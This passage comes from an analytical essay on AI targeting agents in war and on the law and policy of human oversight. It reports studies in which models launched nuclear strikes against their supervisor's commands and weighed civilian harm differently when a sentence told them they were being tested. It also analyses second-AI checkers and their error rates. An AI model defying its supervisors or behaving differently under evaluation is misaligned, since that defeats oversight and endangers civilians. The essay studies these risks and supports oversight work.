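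Jensen and colleagues tested some of the same technology and got much more cautious results. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.2, multiple-choice questions based on 151 expert-written scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of answers and nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent. GPT-5.2 therefore looks cautious when it answers a single question but reckless when it is losing a game with a deadline.

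The answers were also unstable. When the researchers asked the same crisis question five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43 percent of cases. In 24 percent, it mixed nuclear and non-nuclear choices. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese. An officer who asks an agent only once could easily mistake one of several possible answers for a settled judgement.

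The large 2026 models comply fairly well with the law of war. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios drawn from real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law in 92 percent of the decisions that raised a legal constraint, GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85 percent. Asking models to reason step by step raised compliance by about four percentage points on average. Most violations happened because a model did not detect that a rule applied.

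Small models that can run on a laptop near the front complied only 31 to 39 percent of the time, and compressing them to save memory cut this to between 7.5 and 14.5 percent. The large models also handled conflicting intelligence poorly. When Li and colleagues replaced 40 percent of the tactical information with contradictory reports, the quality of Claude's decisions fell from 0.84 to 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the same share of the information lowered it only to 0.74. Models tended to pick one account and ignore the contradiction, which is dangerous in a system meant to merge data.

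Newer models have probably become much more lawful, but we can't measure the improvement by comparing Drinkall's results with those of Li and colleagues, because Drinkall counted strikes in a long game and Li and colleagues scored single plans. Two of the three models that did the scoring for Li and colleagues were also among the best performers. Claude Opus 5.5, a later model than any of these, still usually failed in Vals AI's simulations with the Iranian school.

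Tests may also make models look better than they are. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, collected 12,800 judgements about starting a war from 20 models. Normally, the chance of success mattered most for 17 of them. When an added sentence indicated that this was a test, civilian victims mattered most for 12. An army that makes it obvious that an agent is being tested could therefore approve one that gives less weight to civilian victims in actual use.

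AI agents may also disobey human commands. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes simulations with 12 models from around 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, in which models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands. A way of stopping the model that relies on it to obey is therefore weaker than one that cuts off its access to the weapon.

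### A second AI to check the first

Another AI might be able to follow an agent's steps if people can't. Davidovic finds it hard to imagine any other way to oversee these agents, even after they have acted.

Li and colleagues ran a small test that bears on this idea. Five models judged 27 military decisions, and the researchers compared their verdicts with those of human experts. With checklists written by specialists in military law, the models agreed with the experts 88.9 percent of the time on average. Without checklists they agreed 71.1 percent of the time. The published percentages imply that 14 of the decisions were unlawful and 13 lawful, which makes it possible to separate the two kinds of error:

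| Method | Unlawful decisions that the models missed | Lawful decisions that they wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| With expert checklists | About 16% | About 6% |
| Without checklists | About 37% | 20% |

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 strikes, of which 50 are unlawful, and a second AI checks them at the better of these rates. The second AI would catch 42 of the unlawful strikes and wrongly flag 59 lawful ones. People would then have 101 strikes to review instead of 1,000, and reviewing each one three times, for an hour each time, would take about 13 people working around the clock instead of 125. But eight unlawful strikes would pass without human review. A random check of 100 unflagged strikes would find, on average, fewer than one of these eight.

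Those rates are also optimistic because the test supplied the facts. If a file wrongly describes a school as part of a naval base, a checker with a perfect grasp of the law will still approve the strike. The checker also needs its own sources, because if the first agent selects what it reads, that agent has the same role as Davidovic's prosecutor. Using a model from a different developer may help too, although models trained on similar text can miss the same errors. For absolute limits, such as a no-strike list, ordinary code is a better check than a second language model because people can know in advance how it will apply the rule.

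Davidovic points out that people who supervise a checking system judge whether the checker works, while people who review targets judge whether a particular truck is a launcher. Supervisors therefore need different training, and armies need different ways of assigning responsibility. She thinks an outright ban on these agents is unrealistic. She would instead limit how far human judgement may be from the outcome, and set that limit according to why people want human judgement involved. That is a useful way to divide the problem. If the aim is to prevent wrongful deaths, a well-tested machine check may prevent more of them than a tired officer would. If it is to keep someone responsible, a named person has to set the agent's limits and have the means to learn when it breaks them. If it is to respect the people under attack, in Heyns's sense, no number of machine checks can replace a person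 who thinks about whether to kill.

People can therefore keep control over what an agent may do, which evidence it must show and which doubtful cases come to them, even though they can't follow each step. When a launcher will be gone in ten minutes, they keep that control only if the weapon holds its fire unless someone has had time to review the case. Some launchers will escape because of that rule, so commanders will be under constant pressure to relax it.

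## What do law, military policy and suppliers' terms require of human oversight?

Whether a commander can drop a requirement for human review of targets, for example after a few launchers have escaped during the wait, depends on where the requirement came from. Treaties and customary law bind states. A defence department's directive binds its own staff, but its leaders can rewrite it. A supplier's terms bind only the customers who accepted them, and a remark after a summit binds nobody. No treaty in force mentions a human in the loop or sets a minimum time for reviewing a target, so any legal duty to oversee targeting software has to come from older and more general rules.

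### The duty to verify a target

The most important of these rules is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which sets out the duty of precautions. People who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military one. They must also call off the attack if it becomes apparent that it isn't. The duty applies to every attack, whether or not the officer uses an AI system such as Maven.

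*Feasible* means practicable in the circumstances, given the time, information and equipment available. Planners with months to prepare must therefore check far more than a Patriot crew with a minute to decide. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) cites the legal scholar Marko Milanovic, who argues that the military could have recognised the school because journalists did so from public sources.

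In the article, Natali Gbele argues that the duty to verify extends to checking the AI itself. Verification covers the whole targeting process, including the stage at which software classifies a building. Commanders who attack from a distance have always had to judge how reliable their intelligence is. A report for the international tribunal on NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia added that they must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating intelligence. Gbele concludes that if software now filters that intelligence, commanders have to judge the software as well.

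This seems right, although Gbele calls it an expansion of the duty, and perhaps the duty already covered it. A commander who relied on a drone with a cracked lens could never have claimed to have done everything feasible, and software with an unknown error rate is not very different. It is harder to say how much checking is feasible. She can ask for a neural network's error rate, even though she can't audit the network itself. If her army never measured the error rate, she may have an excuse, but the state's excuse is much weaker.

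Gbele mentions another legal basis for the same result. Article 57 also requires feasible precautions in choosing the "means and methods" of an attack, and one could treat the software as part of those means. But lawyers disagree about whether decision support is a means or method of warfare, so the duty to verify is the firmer basis.

Article 52 adds that a school or a home must be presumed civilian if there is doubt about its use. This protects people only if the person deciding whether to attack knows about the doubt. An officer who sees "communications post, 92 percent" may feel no doubt, even if the analyst who wrote the original record was very unsure.

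### Reviewing weapons before use

Article 36 applies earlier, when a state develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, whether it causes needless suffering and whether its users can direct it at a military target. For an autonomous weapon, the answer to the last question depends heavily on the setting. The reviewers might approve Goalkeeper's autonomous mode for open water but forbid it near an airport.

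A good review could also test the people, for example by having officers work with the software for a week and counting how many of its errors they catch. Article 36 does not explicitly require such a test, and a state can approve its own weapon without showing the review to anyone.

The dispute over means and methods matters even more here, because Article 36 may not apply to decision support. Some targeting software ranks people for bombing, which a map doesn't do. This difference weakens the argument that decision support should be excluded because maps and spreadsheets also inform attacks and nobody reviews them as weapons. A careful state could review targeting software without waiting for lawyers to settle its category.

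Updates can also make a review outdated. If an army replaces its model within 30 days of each new release, as the Pentagon now intends, a review from March may describe a system that is no longer used in May. A major change surely calls for another review, but Article 36 has no threshold for what counts as major.

### States outside the Protocol

Russia, China, Britain, France and Ukraine have joined Additional Protocol I, but the United States, Israel, Iran, India, Pakistan and Turkey have not. Article 57 therefore did not bind Israel in Gaza, or any of the main parties to the Iran war, as a treaty rule.

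Customary international law binds even states that never signed the treaty in which a rule is written down. It consists of practices that states generally follow because they accept them as law. Gbele and the ICRC regard the duty to verify targets as customary. The Pentagon's manual on the law of war also requires feasible precautions to verify that a target is military. The basic duty is therefore fairly well established, though states can still disagree about what it requires in a given case.

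Weapons review has a weaker legal basis. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a United States government paper for diplomats, calls such review a best practice and notes that the Protocol does not bind the country. The Pentagon has required legal reviews of its weapons since 1974, before the Protocol existed, but under its own policy.

Turkey has taken a similar position on newer texts. According to a United Nations transcript, its delegate told a meeting in September 2026 that wording about legal reviews reflects only each state's existing obligations. The delegate added that references to control and human judgement create no new standard and do not require constant human control over a weapon.

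### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, sets American policy on autonomous weapons. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

That phrase does not require a person to approve each attack. American officials have described "appropriate" as a flexible term that depends on the weapon and the situation. In the United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), they connected it to the commander's intent. They argued that weapons that do what their users intend help those users obey the law and limit harm to civilians. This is true when the intentions are sound, but precision has no legal or moral benefit if a commander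 intends to strike every entry on an unchecked list.

The directive's main safeguard is a review by senior officials. Before formal development of a new autonomous weapon begins, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it, and a similar group must approve it again before units receive it. They consider whether engineers have tested it in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts, and whether trained operators can understand its controls. The weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area its users intended, or else stop or ask for further instructions. If the military need is urgent, the deputy secretary can waive the senior review but not the legal review.

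The directive exempts some weapons from the senior review, including supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden attacks. It also exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. If software proposes a truck as a target, an officer accepts the proposal in 45 seconds, and a guided missile hits the truck, the missile counts as semi-autonomous because an operator selected the target. Maven itself doesn't fire anything, so it is hard to call it a weapon system under the directive.

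This gives contractors an incentive to add a step in which a person clicks to accept each target, because that step can move a design out of the most demanding review even if the person has no time to think. The weapon would still have to meet the directive's general requirements on design and testing. The Pentagon's 2020 AI principles, under which staff should use appropriate judgement and care, also apply to decision support, but they include no comparable approval process.

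The 2023 version of the directive still seems to have been in force in July 2026, when Tan called for an update of the Pentagon's definitions, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement by December. Congress has required the Pentagon to report any change to the directive within 30 days, which makes it difficult to repeal the directive quietly but doesn't stop the secretary from loosening the rules.

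### Anthropic's two limits

A supplier can set its own limits. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance inside the United States or for fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026, the Pentagon's new AI strategy directed officials to put language allowing "any lawful use" into AI contracts within 180 days. That language was incompatible with Anthropic's limits.

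Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the company's reasons in a public statement on 26 February. He wrote that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, and he offered to work with the Pentagon on improving them. He did not permanently rule out such weapons, and he supported the partly autonomous ones used in Ukraine. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not kept up with AI, because the government may legally buy scattered records and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

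Pentagon officials replied that they wanted neither use, and that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal. They objected to letting a company decide which lawful operations the military could carry out. Both sides have reasonable arguments. Unlike a supplier, a government answers to voters and courts for how it fights, and no commander wants to negotiate with a software company during an attack. But a manufacturer often knows best where its product fails, and companies are normally free to decline work they consider unsafe. The disagreement was more about who would decide later, when the models had improved and the plans might have changed, than about what the Pentagon planned to do that month.

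Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept. It refused, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use to spy or sabotage. The formal notice followed in early March.

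Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws with different routes of appeal. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the president's order and one of the designations, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The two rulings left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts but let other agencies keep using its models. Both were provisional, so a later judgment or settlement could replace them. Neither ruling depended on how much human control a weapon needs.

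OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon as the deadline passed. Under the wording it published, its models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Since Directive 3000.09 sets no fixed level of control, this adds little to the Pentagon's existing restrictions. OpenAI also said that the contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing. If so, the contract offers limited protection, because a later loosening of the directive would not apply to OpenAI's models.

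Neither company's limit on weapons applies when a person approves the strike, which is the case that matters most for human-machine teams. Claude was helping Maven's users during the first days of the Iran war, at the height of the dispute, and Anthropic's limits allowed this because people approved the strikes. Even if the Pentagon had fully accepted both limits, an officer could still have approved a target in 45 seconds.

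### Geneva: what the experts agreed

States have been discussing rules for autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains.

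From 2024 to 2026 a group of government experts spent 30 days in formal meetings drafting "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. They adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, their chair says the report includes requirements for control and human judgement sufficient to comply with the law and for users to be able to understand a weapon's likely effects, as well as provisions on reducing risk and on accountability.

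The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft, describes the weapons the group had in mind as integrated combinations of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. The chair later stressed that the test is what a system can do, not what its makers designed it for. A Patriot battery would therefore presumably count even when its crew runs it in manual mode. On that basis, a weapon set to find any vehicle of a certain class would also count, but one sent against a single formation that officers have picked out would not. Software that only recommends targets seems to fall outside the description.

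Before the final session, the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) praised the draft for capturing much of the discussion and reflecting real areas of agreement. The final version disappointed many supporters of a treaty. Human Rights Watch called it "significantly watered down" in *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), and Austria's delegate complained that a few countries had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

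### For and against a treaty

Austria and six other states (Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) then proposed 25 days of treaty negotiations in 2027, according to Magnus Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026). Peru's ambassador suggested a slower timetable, with a draft protocol by 2028. Løvold followed the talks closely but is not a neutral observer, because he writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, which campaigns for rules on AI weapons.

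Austria set out the majority's case at the preparatory meeting. Its delegate argued that technology is advancing too fast for more open-ended discussion, which would not resolve the remaining differences, and that without common rules each country will interpret the law in its own way. According to the legal news site Jurist, many governments also hold that the drafters of the existing law never had automated targeting in mind.

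Counts of the majority that supports binding rules on autonomous weapons vary. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the count as 98 halfway through the November conference, and Jurist adds that this includes states merely open to negotiating. The campaign has also counted 130 supporters, presumably including countries outside the CCW. In late October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject, as Løvold reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). A vote for a resolution doesn't commit a country to a treaty, but opponents of new rules are clearly a small minority.

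In a working paper on 4 November, the United States proposed five more years of expert work on a non-binding text. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) quotes the paper at length. The United States argued that governments could adopt and update such a text faster than a treaty, and that it would avoid separate legal regimes for countries that ratify and countries that don't. It also denied that anyone had shown autonomous weapons to be inherently indiscriminate, and argued that states' existing use of autonomy shows it can "reduce the risks to civilians".

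The point about speed is fair, since treaties are slow to amend. The point about separate regimes is weaker, because a non-binding text avoids that problem only by imposing no legal obligations. The claim about civilians may be true of some weapons, since a missile that recognises its target can miss less often than one that doesn't. But the paper bases this claim on state practice, and states rarely publish the error rates needed to check it.

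Russia's delegate told the preparatory meeting that international law already applies fully to autonomous weapons and that there was no convincing argument for additional restrictions. He called human control important but wanted each state to choose the form and methods of that control. The Russian Federation (2024) had written earlier that existing law does not need adapting to these weapons.

Russia's conduct in Ukraine counts against its assurance that it can be trusted to choose its own safeguards. Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026) describes Russian operators deliberately hunting civilians with drones on fibre-optic cables. Short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, 120 percent more casualties than in 2024. The deliberate attacks were already illegal, and a person was fully in control of them. They therefore also count against any hope that a rule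 on human control would be enough, because such a rule restrains only operators who want to spare civilians or who fear punishment.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the proposal to negotiate a binding protocol shrank over the week. By Thursday evening, delegates had put all its operative parts in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday the proposal became a "framework protocol", a term few people in the room could define. It then became an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements.

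At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft mandate was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". The promise of a treaty had already been dropped, but Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, both had been removed. On 21 November the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

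The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to write this instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it is binding. Switzerland, which presided, called the result a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted that there was no clear mandate to negotiate. The Swiss view is defensible because governments have at least agreed to produce a text rather than continue discussions. But Russia or the United States can still veto a binding version, and both have given reasons for doing so.

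Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. When the CCW failed to ban anti-personnel mines, a group of governments negotiated a separate treaty in 1997. Most countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not. A treaty on autonomous weapons made the same way would probably also lack the countries with the most advanced systems, at least at first, though it could still influence what their allies agree to buy and use.

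### The understanding between Trump and Xi

The United States and China may have agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the agreement after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026. Voice of America (November 2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, reported that no written statement released after the talks contained it.

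Presidents Biden and Xi made a firmer promise in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put it in writing. The new understanding would cover far more decisions, but nobody has defined "involved". An officer who spends two seconds on a target would therefore count as involved, and neither country could show that the other had broken the understanding. The new statement still has some value as a sign that neither leader wants to be seen defending fully automated war, and negotiators could build on it.

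### Which rules could expose a rubber stamp?

Suppose that in an eight-hour shift an officer reviews 400 targets proposed by a program, an average of 72 seconds each, and approves them all. Those numbers alone don't prove that her review is a formality, and the rules differ in whether anyone would find out if it were.

| Rule | Does it cover her approvals? | Who could discover that they were a formality? |
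|---|---|---|
| Article 57, or the customary duty to verify | Yes, in every attack | Military investigators, courts or an international inquiry, usually after a disaster |
| Article 36 | Disputed for decision support | The state's own reviewers, if they test officers along with the software |
| Directive 3000.09 | Mostly not, because a person selects the targets | Senior officials, for autonomous weapons only |
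| Anthropic's and OpenAI's limits on weapons | No | Nobody |
| The Geneva elements | Apparently not | Nobody so far |
| The US-Chinese understanding | Perhaps | Nobody |

The duty to verify is the most promising of these because it covers what people did as well as whether they were present. An investigator could compare the 72 seconds with the time available, see which documents the officer opened and ask what she had been told about the software's errors. If she had a week and never opened the file, that would be strong evidence that the army had not done everything feasible, and her signature alone would not be enough to answer it.

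But the investigator needs records for this, and Article 57 does not explicitly require an army to log how long officers take or how often they reject a target. It also does not give outsiders access to any logs that exist. The Pentagon can keep even a finished inquiry secret, as it has with Minab. Investigations also tend to start after a building has been destroyed, so a headquarters that approved every target would attract no attention if its software happened to make no serious mistakes.

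The Pentagon could extend its directive to decision support and require a review that tests the officers along with the software before use. Such a review could find the weakness earlier. But officers may be more careful when they know reviewers are watching than they will be after six weeks of war, so someone would have to repeat the test during operations.

A supplier could also help if its contract gave it the right to see rejection rates or required the customer to record them. Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated over what the military may do with a model rather than over evidence of how people supervise it. A clause about records might have been easier to agree on because it would not have let a company veto any operation.

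Congress doesn't have to wait for the Geneva talks to act on this. It already requires annual reports on the autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves and deploys. It could ask for similar reports on targeting software, including review times, rejection rates and the results of tests with planted errors. It could also have an inspector outside the chain of command check those reports. Much of the detail would have to stay classified, but a committee that saw 400 approvals and no rejections could still question that record.
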